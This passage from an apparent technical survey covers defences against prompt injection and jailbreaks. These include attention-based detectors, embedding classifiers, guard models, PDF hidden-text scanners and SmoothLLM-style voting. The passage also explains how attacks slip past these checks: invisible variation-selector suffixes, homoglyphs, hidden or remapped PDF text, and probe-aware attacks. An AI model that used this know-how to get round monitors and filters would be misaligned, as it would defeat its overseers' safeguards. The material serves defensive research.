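and the detector's score is the sum of each head's weight times its attention share, Σ w·f. The share f is the attention to the instruction divided by the attention to the instruction and data together. Suppose one head's share falls from 0.60 to 0.40 under attack and another's rises from 0.30 to 0.50, all with standard deviations of 0.1. A plain average of the two is 0.45 in both cases and reveals nothing. AttnDA gives the heads weights of −10 and 10. A typical harmless input then scores −10 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.30 = −3, and a typical attack scores −10 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.50 = 1.

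With training examples from AgentDojo, AttnDA reached an average AUROC of 0.94, but memory limits restricted Kawasaki and Lee to 51 cases, which they had to divide between training and testing. Their 95% interval of about 0.84 to 1.00 accounts for uncertainty from the small test set but not from the small training set. When they resampled the training data, about a quarter of the heads in Qwen2 changed direction fairly often, so the figure of 41.7% is only approximate.

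AttnDA improved much less without training examples from the same setting. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other three benchmarks, its AUROC on AgentDojo was between 0.62 and 0.65. The better classifier therefore does not fulfil the original promise of a detector that developers can set up once and use anywhere.

### Whether the injection is present or succeeds

A model may ignore an injection in its input. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested Attention Tracker on two newer open models, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each. They scored the attacks that the model followed separately from those it resisted.

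| Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.887 | 0.636 | 0.707 |

These AUROCs suggest that the focus score indicates whether an injection is about to control the answer more than whether one is present. PIShield, a detector that learns to recognise injected prompts from the model's internal numbers, showed the reverse pattern. On the Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones. This may be because blatant injections are easy both for such a detector to recognise and for the model to reject.

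Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording or length. They had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, and on Gemma these replacements made up 234 of the 569 successes. On Qwen they made up only 53 of 800, yet the gap between successful and failed attacks was just as large, so the replacements probably don't explain the gap.

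Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a detector around this distinction. For each head it computes

ρ = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data),

which is the same share that AttnDA uses. Two simple classifiers then use these values. The existence probe learns from harmless and attacked inputs to estimate whether an injection is present. The breach probe learns only from attacks, which the researchers labelled by whether the model had followed them, and estimates whether an injection will succeed. BASIS rejects an input only if both estimates exceed their thresholds. An email with a 99% chance of containing an injection but a 5% chance of a breach would normally pass, so the user still gets a summary of it.

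The existence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on six models and four tasks. When Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. The two probes use mostly different attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe needed about ten heads per task, while the breach probe typically used 100 to 300.

The second probe avoids many needless rejections. In one test, Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts under a basic prompt and resisted 322 of 500 attacks. Attention Tracker still rejected all 322, whereas BASIS rejected 12.4% of them, but 1.6% of the 500 attacks succeeded and got past BASIS. Averaged over all models and tasks, BASIS caught 93.2% of successful attacks and needlessly rejected 18.4% of failed ones. Translation was the hardest task, with 30.7% needless rejections. Attacks designed with access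 to the probes' scores weakened the breach probe in one of four tests, though BASIS still blocked most of them.

The perfect detection of injections is less impressive than it sounds. Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 in this study, far above its results on the attacks that Gupta and Tembey used. Qin and colleagues built their standard attacks from 18 templates, which all placed the injection after the data and ended with the same demand to output nothing else. The existence probe also scored perfectly when they trained it on one type of attack and tested it on the others, but all types shared that ending. Real injections vary more in position and wording.

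### Harmless instructions in the data

Many texts that an assistant processes contain instructions that are not attacks. For example, a grammar tool might return advice to simplify long sentences, which is what the user wants. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors often flag such advice because they only check whether the data contain an instruction. Their detector distinguishes between instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text without relevant instructions.

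AlignSentinel also uses the attention from every input token to every token of the higher-priority instruction, in all heads, rather than an average of a few heads at the last token. On the benchmark that Jia and colleagues created, which covers eight areas such as shopping and teaching, it made almost no errors in recognising conflicting instructions. On an outside benchmark, the better of its two versions missed 4% to 10% of the conflicting instructions in users' messages, depending on the model.

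On their own benchmark, Attention Tracker missed 49% to 95% of attacks in users' messages and 1% to 49% of those in tool outputs, depending on the area. It raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless messages from users, so a different threshold would have caught more attacks there. But the threshold used already raised false alarms on up to 15% of harmless tool outputs. A high AUROC only means that some threshold works well on a given dataset. A developer still has to find one that suits every kind of input the application will receive.

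### Access to the model and a known boundary

All these methods require information from inside the model. Companies that run their own models can get it, but customers who use a commercial model through an API normally can't. Hung and colleagues suggest that providers could share the focus score instead of the full attention data. A customer could also compute the score on a small open model, but the small model may not be distracted by the same inputs as the larger one.

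Hung and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, because the model computes attention anyway. But storing the weights can take a lot of memory. Kawasaki and Lee's software stored the weights between every pair of tokens in every head, which raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. Attention Tracker and AttnDA need only the weights of the last token, so better software could avoid most of this memory use. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that uses the first few tokens of the answer instead, so the model has to start answering before the detector can judge the input.

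The defender must also know which tokens are instruction and which are data. This is easy when an application inserts an email into a fixed prompt, but even then software can misplace the boundary. Kawasaki and Lee found that the public code for Attention Tracker added a second start-of-text marker for some models, which shifted the boundary by one token. With the error corrected, results on short prompts were about as good as before.

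In a jailbreak, there may be no boundary between instructions and data, since the user writes the request and wants the model to follow it. A detector could treat the developer's system prompt as the instruction and the user's whole message as data. Jia and colleagues tested attacks in users' messages this way, and Attention Tracker missed the most attacks in that setting.

### Invisible characters remain untested

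The tests described here used readable injections, except for some visible but unreadable strings that Qin and colleagues found by automated search. Gao and colleagues reported that their invisible suffixes shifted attention, but they measured this by erasing tokens in a single example, not from attention weights. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in PDF files, warns that a detector trained on one hiding method may fail on another.

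The attention formula gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens, the data have 80, and one head gives each instruction token a score 5 higher than each data token. The instruction tokens then count e⁵, or about 148, times as much as the others, and the head's attention to the instruction is

(20 × 148) / (20 × 148 + 80) ≈ 97%.

An invisible suffix of 800 variation selectors adds about 3,144 tokens. If these tokens have the same attention score as ordinary data, attention to the instruction falls to about 48%, which might well trigger an alarm. But a random suffix or a harmless report of the same length would lower it just as much. A hidden message of 12 tag characters adds only about 48 tokens and lowers attention to the instruction to about 96%. A detector would detect this message only if the model decoded it and began treating it as an instruction.

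A single attention check may run before the model has decoded a hidden message. In Graves's experiment, models followed hidden messages far more often when they could run code to decode them. The instruction then appears in readable form in the tool's output, so a detector would have to compute a new focus score after each tool call. Many imperceptible changes also contain no instruction. An invisible character that splits the word "funding" to fool a spam filter gives the model nothing to follow in place of its own instruction, so there is no reason to expect a distraction effect.

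It would be fairly easy to test whether Attention Tracker's focus score can detect invisible suffixes, because Gao and colleagues took the tasks for their prompt-injection test from Open-Prompt-Injection, one of the two benchmarks on which Attention Tracker did so well. The experiment would compare the focus score for tuned suffixes and random ones of the same length on the two Llama models, where only the tuned suffixes worked. If the score fell equally for both, it would be responding to the extra tokens. A larger fall for the tuned suffixes would be the first direct evidence that attention weights can reveal a successful invisible attack.

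## Judging the meaning of an input

Semantic detection scores a message by whether its request is harmful, rather than by odd characters, improbable tokens or shifted attention. It should therefore give a harmful question a high score even in flawless English, and a shopping list a low score even if it is full of typos. In their better tests, semantic detectors catch about 95% of harmful requests, but they do much worse on requests unlike those their developers used to build them. Altered characters can also cause them to misjudge a request, and they can't assess a perturbation that carries no message.

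### Meaning is not the same as oddness

Some detectors of odd text also use embeddings. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) describes one that hides important words one at a time and measures how far the text's embedding moves. The embedding moved about 1.9 times as far for texts an attacker had altered as for normal ones. The best version was 75.5% to 96.8% accurate, depending on the dataset, model and attack. But the test texts were reviews and news items, and the detector only estimates whether someone has tampered with the words, so there is no reason to expect it to flag a plainly worded request for help with a crime.

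Semantic detectors work in three main ways. Some compare a message's embedding with those of known attacks, some use a classifier trained on harmful and harmless examples, and others use a guard model, which is a language model that applies a policy to the text.

### Distance to known attacks

An embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. If every list has length 1, the cosine similarity of two lists u and v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ, which is 1 when they are identical. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, stored the embeddings of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. They score a new message x by its highest similarity to any stored prompt c:

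s(x) = max f(x)·c,

where f(x) is the message's embedding. The real lists have 1,024 numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the stored prompts are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) and the message is (0.6, 0.8), the similarities are 0.96 and 0.80. The score is 0.96, well above the threshold of 0.66 that the researchers used for all languages.

The method needs no training. Comparing a message with every stored prompt takes about 14 million multiplications, far fewer than computing the message's embedding requires. The results on English prompts varied greatly.

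| Test set | AUROC | Attacks caught at a false positive rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the codebook's source | 0.829 | 25.6% |
| Collection of typical prompt injections | 0.993 | 91.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 23.0% |
| Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 3.3% |

The filter evidently recognises familiar kinds of attack better than harmful requests in general. It worked well on the collection of typical injections because many followed familiar templates, and it still caught 78.5% to 87.7% of them after translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic. JailbreakBench and Aegis contain more varied harmful requests, often without the usual jailbreak phrases.

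General-purpose embeddings tend to place texts about the same topic close together, whatever the writer intends. A question about making a poison may therefore be close to one about treating poisoning. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, fine-tuned an embedding model to bring prompts with the same safety label closer together. They then divided the harmful and harmless prompts into clusters and stored the centre of each cluster. If a new prompt is at distance d_h from the nearest harmful centre and d_b from the nearest harmless one, its score is

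exp(−d_h/T) / (exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)),

where a smaller T makes the score react more sharply to the difference. With d_h = 0.2, d_b = 0.5 and T = 0.1, the score is about 0.95.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points. On WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the detector missed 6.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 5.0% of harmless ones. Qiu and Li had tuned it separately for each benchmark. On a different benchmark, without further tuning, it missed 26.1% of harmful inputs on average and flagged 32.6% of harmless ones.

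### Classifiers trained on attacks

A classifier can learn directly which combinations of numbers in an embedding indicate harm. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses a small embedding model that produces 384 numbers. Its simplest classifier, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm.

They trained their classifiers on 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on 4,568 others. Logistic regression caught 94.7% of harmful prompts with a reported false positive rate of 5.4%. The whole check took 53 milliseconds on average, compared with a reported 255 for the guard model Llama Guard 2. A classifier made of many decision trees caught 95.9% and took 70 milliseconds.

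The false positive rates are doubtful. The tree-based classifier's results imply more than 100 false positives among the 2,000 harmless test prompts, but the paper also reports that none of these prompts scored above 0.027, which would mean no false positives at the normal threshold of 0.25. All the harmless prompts came from one collection, AlpacaEval, and the harmful ones came from others, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise AlpacaEval's style.

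The tree-based classifier also flagged all 60 harmful requests followed by visible strings resembling adversarial suffixes. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the readable request dominates the embedding, while the suffix adds mostly meaningless noise. But the classifier missed all 60 requests placed in a harmless-looking frame. It caught them only when the threshold was set to 0.03, and the claim that this caused no false alarms depends on the same doubtful scores.

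### Guard models and Constitutional Classifiers

A guard model can use context and general knowledge that a small classifier lacks. For example, its policy may prohibit help with weapons but allow a history lesson about them. The guard model's test results therefore depend on whether its policy matches the test's labels. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of ordinary and adversarial prompts, Qiu and Li's detector was 95.2% accurate and Meta's Llama Guard 3 was 71.2% accurate. This comparison favours their detector because they tuned it to the benchmark but left Llama Guard unchanged.

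Anthropic trains guard models from a written policy called a constitution. An example constitution for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permits explanations of school chemistry but prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each permitted and prohibited category. The developers add translations, paraphrases and jailbreak versions, then train one guard to judge prompts and another to judge answers. The answer guard reassesses the answer at each token, so it can stop a harmful answer before it is complete. To cover a new danger, developers can change the constitution and generate new examples.

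Anthropic invited 405 people to try to make an early version of the system answer ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a single jailbreak that got the system to answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict for everyday use.

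A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without guards. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Computation rose by 23.7%. The attempts were automated and covered only ten questions, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how well the system would block people who keep adapting their attacks.

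The guard that judged only answers could miss coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two guards with one that judges the answer together with the prompt. Testers found two serious weaknesses in the new design in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in the older design in 695,000. A weakness counted as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions in enough detail.

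The newest version is a cascade: it first screens exchanges with a probe, a simple classifier that works on numbers the protected model already computes, and sends only suspicious ones to a separate guard. This takes about a fortieth of the computation that the single guard needed. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, but no attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

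The flag rate of 0.05% is less than a hundredth of the 5.4% false positive rate that Ahmed and colleagues report. The difference is partly due to the task, because Anthropic's system screens for help with a few kinds of weapon, which don't come up in most conversations. A guard against every kind of harmful request has many more borderline cases to judge.

### One question in three forms

The table compares three versions of a harmful question, one in plain text, one with a few homoglyphs, and one with an invisible suffix of 800 variation selectors. The entries are predictions based on how each detector works, not measured results.

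| Detector | Plain question | With homoglyphs | With an invisible suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Caught if it resembles a stored attack | Unfamiliar word pieces may lower the similarity | Unchanged if the tokenizer removes the suffix, otherwise unpredictable |
| Trained classifier | Caught if it resembles the training examples | May miss the words that indicate harm | Also depends on the tokenizer |
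| Guard model | Caught if the policy prohibits it | Often recovers the words, but may misread them | Can still judge the question, unless the suffix disturbs the guard too |

A guard usually has its own tokenizer, so it may split an input into different tokens than the protected model does. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared the tokenizers of Llama Guard and DeBERTa, a smaller model often used for classification. On the same 100 random strings, Llama Guard's tokenizer produced about 1.7 times as many tokens as DeBERTa's, though the ratio may differ for normal text.

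The effect of the invisible suffix depends on the tokenizer. Kushnerov and colleagues filter out non-standard Unicode characters before passing a text to their word-based detectors, so only the question should remain. Other tokenizers may turn the suffix into one or more unknown tokens, or split it into thousands of bytes.

Thousands of extra tokens could change an embedding considerably. The model that Ahmed and colleagues use computes an embedding for each token and averages them:

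e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

A 15-token question with a visible 20-token suffix supplies 43% of the terms in this average. If a tokenizer of this kind turned the invisible suffix into 3,144 tokens, the question would supply only 0.5%. The question's influence could fall by less than this, because attention carries information about the question to other positions before the model takes the average.

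*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* found that many language models are resilient to invisible characters. A small classifier used as a guard may lack this resilience, so it may also miss text that the protected model can read. Zychlinski and Kainan describe the same problem with ciphers, which guards often fail to recognise even though the protected model can still interpret the request.

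A probe avoids the mismatch between tokenizers because it uses the protected model's own activations. But an attack that changes these activations might also mislead the probe.

### How much altered characters weaken detection

The broadest recent test used visible changes that leave the text easy for people to read. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Chinese messages and asked 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to act as moderators. People shown the altered characters without context identified 99.1% of them. The alterations raised the share of harmful messages the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of other messages they wrongly flagged by 4.7 points.

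Overall accuracy fell by only five points, although the models kept just 75.7% of the decisions that had been correct on the original messages. Some wrong decisions became right, which offset part of the loss. Altering the words that determined the correct label did more damage than altering the surrounding text, as expected if the models had lost part of the meaning. Some messages were hard to classify even before they were altered, and the human annotators often disagreed before settling on a final label.

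Smaller classifiers can lose much more. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a classifier that recognises AI-written text and is based on RoBERTa, an older language model. Homoglyphs reduced its detection rate from 100% to 59%. Like many attack detectors, this classifier depends on familiar word pieces, although it doesn't look for attacks itself. In the tests by Kushnerov and colleagues, altered characters reduced one word-based detector's F1 score to about 2% of its normal value.

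Training on altered text can help a classifier recognise the alterations without making it better at judging meaning. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) trained three classifiers to separate clean sentences from sentences containing homoglyphs, zero-width characters, emoji and fragments of instructions. All three were about 99% accurate, but in one of them the closest clean and altered sentences had embeddings 1.02 apart, less than the average distance of 1.71 between two clean sentences.

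Mashaido and Das interpret this as a hidden weakness. A detector based on distance might confuse such a pair, but the evidence is limited. The smallest distance between any clean and any altered sentence was 1.02, while the average was 24.34. Mashaido and Das also generated the clean sentences from templates and applied the alterations at random, so some sentences may have changed very little.

### Harmless text with alarming words

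Over-blocking happens when a detector flags harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. For example, it may flag a programmer's question about how to kill a process, or a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is fatal.

Adding known attacks to a codebook can cause a filter to flag more harmless prompts. The filter of Alanova and colleagues scores a message by its highest similarity to any stored prompt, so a new entry can raise the score but never lower it. In one test with a loose threshold, using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised detection from 94.8% to 98.1%, but also raised the share of harmless English prompts flagged from 63.2% to 80.1%.

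Qiu and Li tested conversations from a dataset in which about half the harmless examples contained harmful or toxic vocabulary. When their detector judged each message alone, it flagged at least one message in 51.2% of the harmless conversations. When it also received the user's earlier messages, the figure fell to 22.0%, and the detector still caught 95.8% of the harmful conversations. Context evidently helps, but checking every message creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each message, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 23% of harmless five-message conversations.

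Sharma and colleagues reduced over-blocking partly by adding many more permitted categories to the constitution. Harmless chemistry questions still caused more false alarms than everyday conversation did. In the newer system, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate guard models did.

### When there is no message to judge

An invisible suffix made of variation selectors has no meaning that a detector could compare with a policy. But in a jailbreak, the harmful question is still readable, so a guard can block the attack without detecting the suffix. Semantic detection is therefore useful against the suffixes of Gao and colleagues, provided that the extra tokens don't cause the guard to misclassify the question.

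A hidden message must be decoded before a guard can judge its meaning. Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect of decoding on requests in Base64, a visible encoding. Their tree-based classifier caught all 100 requests when a program decoded them first, but only 7% when they were left encoded.

Small pixel changes can mislead a model without adding anything harmful to the text or the picture for a guard to detect. Suppose a user asks for a description of a dog photograph that an attacker has altered so that the model describes a cat. The request and both animals are harmless. If the changes also mislead the guard's image encoder, its embedding may indicate a cat. A guard that checks answers could stop an altered image from producing instructions for a crime, but it would find nothing harmful in "This is a cat". To detect that error, a system needs a second reading of the picture to compare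 with the first, for example from a slightly altered copy.

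## Comparing several readings of the same input

Comparison methods make a second version of an input that a person would understand in the same way, and treat a difference between the readings of the two versions as a warning sign. They work well on documents with hidden text and on the visible adversarial suffixes of 2023. However, they can require far more computation than other checks, and the formal guarantees for two of them have little practical use against long invisible suffixes.

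### Two versions that should agree

Suppose x is an input, T(x) is the second version, and R is the software's reading. The detector measures the difference

D(R(x), R(T(x)))

and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. For a document, T might render the page as an image. For a suspected jailbreak, it might change a few letters, and for a photograph, it might compress the file. Software engineers use the same principle in metamorphic testing, when they don't know the correct output of a program but know that two outputs should agree.

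The detector doesn't need a list of known attacks, but it depends on a suitable T. If T changes the input too little, the attack still works and both readings are wrong in the same way. If T changes the input too much, the readings of harmless inputs also differ.

### Reading a page back from its image

*PhantomLint* describes a tool that compares a document's stored text with what is visible on the page. The tool splits a PDF or web page into short blocks and uses embeddings to find passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review". If it finds one, it renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block. It then runs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters, and lists the stored words that the OCR did not find. It raises an alarm if those words overlap with the suspicious passage. The area has to be small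 because the same words may be visible elsewhere on the page.

OCR can detect text that a human reader would miss. It recognised barely off-white text on a white background, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

The tool detected the prompts in all 26 test documents, which covered nine ways of hiding text, and in all 113 real documents with hidden prompts. It did not flag six other documents whose prompts were visible. Murray had found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's list. The results therefore show that the comparison works once the tool has selected a passage to check, but not how often the tool would miss prompts with unfamiliar wording.

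Among 3,257 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, the tool raised three alarms, all false. The OCR had misread non-English letters in two papers and deliberately tiny print in the third. The rate is low partly because the tool uses a phrase list and never checks most of the text. A question followed by 800 variation selectors would probably not reach the OCR step unless it resembled one of the ten phrases. A tool that compared every character would find the selectors easily, because OCR can't return a character that leaves no mark on the page. But it would also flag the zero-width characters in ordinary Persian.

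A guard that receives only the extracted text has much less information. In *CrackedPDFs*, Meta's Prompt-Guard caught 25% of hidden prompts with text alone. A detector that also used the PDF's structure, such as the colour, size and position of text, missed 2 of 973 prompts and flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. However, all the files came from one generator, and the detector did worse than guessing on prompts spelled out as acrostics when it had not been trained on any.

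### Fonts, layout and legitimate hidden text

A PDF font contains the shapes to draw, and a separate table can map each shape to a letter for software that extracts the text. The letters in the table can differ from those drawn on the page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, describe 25 ways to build a PDF whose extracted text differs from the visible page. Between 12 and 21 of these methods worked on each of the seven commercial AI services they tested.

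Harmless files can have incomplete font tables too. Liu and Ming's scanner, which looks for risky structures in a PDF without rendering it, flagged the fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. They inspected 30 font alarms and found no attacks. Most of the alarms came from papers made with LaTeX, a typesetting program popular with scientists.

Layout causes a different problem, because a file doesn't have to store words in reading order. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a Word paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with a floating text box that places "not" before the last word. Some extraction software drops the box, and some moves its text to the end. PhantomLint checks only whether each stored word is visible, so it would miss a change in order. A strict comparison of word order would flag many ordinary two-column pages. Li's tool, Prism,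 tolerates reordered lines when it checks another program's output, so it misses attacks that rearrange single-line text boxes.

Two programs can place the same box differently on the rendered page, so when position matters, Prism renders the file with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look and reports an ambiguity if they disagree. In a test with 26 slide layouts, it recovered the reading order of all 14 that had a clear one. Prism's file-based rules missed a passage in extremely small, 0.5-point type, and Li has not yet tested whether the rendering step would catch it.

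Some differences between stored and displayed content are normal. A spreadsheet may store 1,000,000 but display 1,000 because it is set to show thousands. Li used this feature to mislead seven of eight chat assistants and coding agents in at least nine of ten trials, without hiding any text or adding an instruction. Prism works out the displayed number from the file's formatting rules, so the model receives 1,000.

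Hidden text can also be legitimate. Scanned documents often contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. A comparison handles these documents better than a ban on invisible text would, because the layer matches the words on the page. But hidden text that differs from the page can also serve an honest purpose. *IntraGuard* (2026) proposes that review committees hide text in manuscripts to stop reviewers from handing their work to chatbots. With three of its methods, the protected pages looked the same as the originals in six PDF readers and browsers. A comparison could reveal such text, but not who hid it or why.

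Few assistants seem to make this comparison. In December 2025, Paz asked 11 of them whether the web page with the altered font was safe, and none detected the dangerous instructions that a visitor would read.

### SmoothLLM and the vote over noisy copies

A visible adversarial suffix often stops working if a few of its characters change, while a person can still read a request with some typos. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence on this difference. It makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. It alters the whole prompt because a suffix could be anywhere in it. The model answers every copy, and a judge, for example another model, labels each answer harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers if more than half are harmful, and a harmless one otherwise.

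The guarantee requires the suffix to be k-unstable, meaning the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds exactly. On Llama 2, the attack's success rate fell quickly as they changed more characters, but did not reach zero. They therefore allow an attack to survive k or more changes with a probability of at most ε.

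Suppose the prompt has m characters, the suffix has s of them, and SmoothLLM changes M characters per copy. The chance α that one copy produces a harmless answer is then at least

(1 − ε) · Σ C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and s,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sum is the chance that at least k of the changes land in the suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use an example with m = 240, s = 100, M = 24, k = 6 and ε = 0.05. The sum is then about 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.93.

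With ten copies, a tie counts as harmless, so the defence needs at least five harmless answers. The probability of this is

Σ C(10, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)¹⁰⁻ᵗ, summed from t = 5 to 10.

| Chance that one copy gives a harmless answer | Chance that the vote stops the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15.0% |
| 0.50 | 62.3% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% |
| 0.93 | 99.998% |

Voting greatly increases a good chance of stopping an attack but reduces a poor one. The last row is probably too optimistic, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε as an average over many suffixes. If 5% of suffixes still worked after every change and the rest never did, the average would be the same, but voting over ten copies would stop only about 95% of attacks.

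In Robey and colleagues' experiments, automatically generated suffixes succeeded in 98% of cases on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 without a defence. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt with randomly replaced characters. Against an automated method that writes fluent jailbreaks, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

### Erase-and-check

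*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, which removes text instead of changing it and doesn't need the model to answer. It runs a safety filter on the complete prompt, then deletes tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion, until it has removed d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

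Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens to a harmful request. Once erase-and-check has deleted those 20 tokens, the filter receives the original request. If the filter would flag that request on its own, erase-and-check must flag the attack too, whatever the 20 tokens are. The guarantee therefore requires that the suffix have at most d tokens and that the filter recognise the bare request.

The guaranteed detection rate is the filter's detection rate on requests without suffixes. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose but tested on only 120 requests. As Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions*, a fluent jailbreak usually has no separate suffix to erase or disturb, so neither this guarantee nor SmoothLLM's applies to it.

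### A hidden suffix of 800 characters

A suffix of 800 variation selectors has about 3,144 tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer. Kumar and colleagues tested erase-and-check on harmless prompts by deleting at most 30 tokens, enough to remove about eight selectors. The guarantee holds for any maximum number of deletions, d, so a developer could set d to 3,144, but the filter might then run 3,145 times on one message.

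Long harmless messages would go through just as many checks. If the filter wrongly flagged one text in 10,000 and its errors were independent, it would reject about 27% of these messages. The real share would probably be lower, because consecutive versions differ by only one token, so the filter would tend to classify them the same way.

Deleting text repeatedly is unnecessary here because a program can strip variation selectors in one pass and run the filter on the clean question. Erase-and-check needs repeated deletions only because the start of a visible suffix is unknown.

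SmoothLLM makes many changes to the suffix. If the question has 60 characters and SmoothLLM changes 10% of the total, about 80 changes land in the suffix and six in the question. It is unknown whether 80 changes would break the attack, because Gao and colleagues did not test this. Their results with random suffixes suggest that the strict condition fails for some questions, since a random suffix differs from a tuned one in almost every position but still worked on some questions with Vicuna and Mistral. The weaker condition is more plausible for the two Llama models, where random suffixes almost never worked.

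### A second look at a picture

Checks based on text length and perplexity don't carry over to pixel changes. An altered picture has as many pixels and visual tokens as the original, and most vision-language models assign no probabilities to either. Comparing a model's readings of several versions of the picture can still work, because many changes to a picture make little difference to a person.

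One of the simplest methods is to round the colour values. If a program reduces 256 levels to 16, all values from 112 to 127 become the same, so an attacker's change from 120 to 126 disappears. But rounding enlarges a change from 120 to 128, because those values fall in different groups.

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Random noise, by contrast, leaves the attacker's change in place, and in the linear account of pixel attacks that change would keep its full effect. Noise can therefore expose an attack only if the model's response depends on a precise pattern that the noise disturbs.

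A developer can use the processed picture for cleaning or detection. Cleaning means giving the model only the processed version and hoping that the attack no longer works. Detection means comparing the model's responses to the original and the processed version. If the original produces "a cat on a sofa" and the compressed copy produces "a dog on a sofa", something is probably wrong. The comparison should use meaning instead of exact words, since "a puppy on a couch" means nearly the same thing as "a dog on a sofa".

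The same idea could expose text that appears only when a picture is scaled down. For an ordinary picture, OCR should return roughly the same words from the full-size and reduced versions, apart from small print that becomes illegible.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) detects attacks in both text and images by comparing whole answers. It has 18 ways to alter an input, 16 random and two guided by the input's meaning. It sends several altered versions to the model and flags the input if the answers differ too much in meaning. The choice of alteration strongly affects which attacks it detects, so by default it combines several. Any method of this type seems likely to flag some harmless requests, such as one for a poem, because the answers can vary widely, and to miss attacks that survive every alteration, because the answers are then consistent.

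Other detectors compare layers inside the model. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, assume that an attack on an image classifier barely changes the output of most layers but causes a large jump at a few. Their first test uses small networks, trained on harmless pictures, to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last one. If the early layers still represent an altered picture of a dog as a dog, but the last layer represents it as a cat, the reconstruction should be poor.

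The second test slightly transforms the picture, in up to six ways, and divides the change in the classifier's output by the change in its inner layers. Suppose the inner layers change by 0.4 for both a harmless picture and an altered one. If the output changes by 0.02 for the harmless picture and 0.6 for the altered one, the ratios are 0.05 and 1.5. The full score also gives more weight to pictures the classifier is uncertain about.

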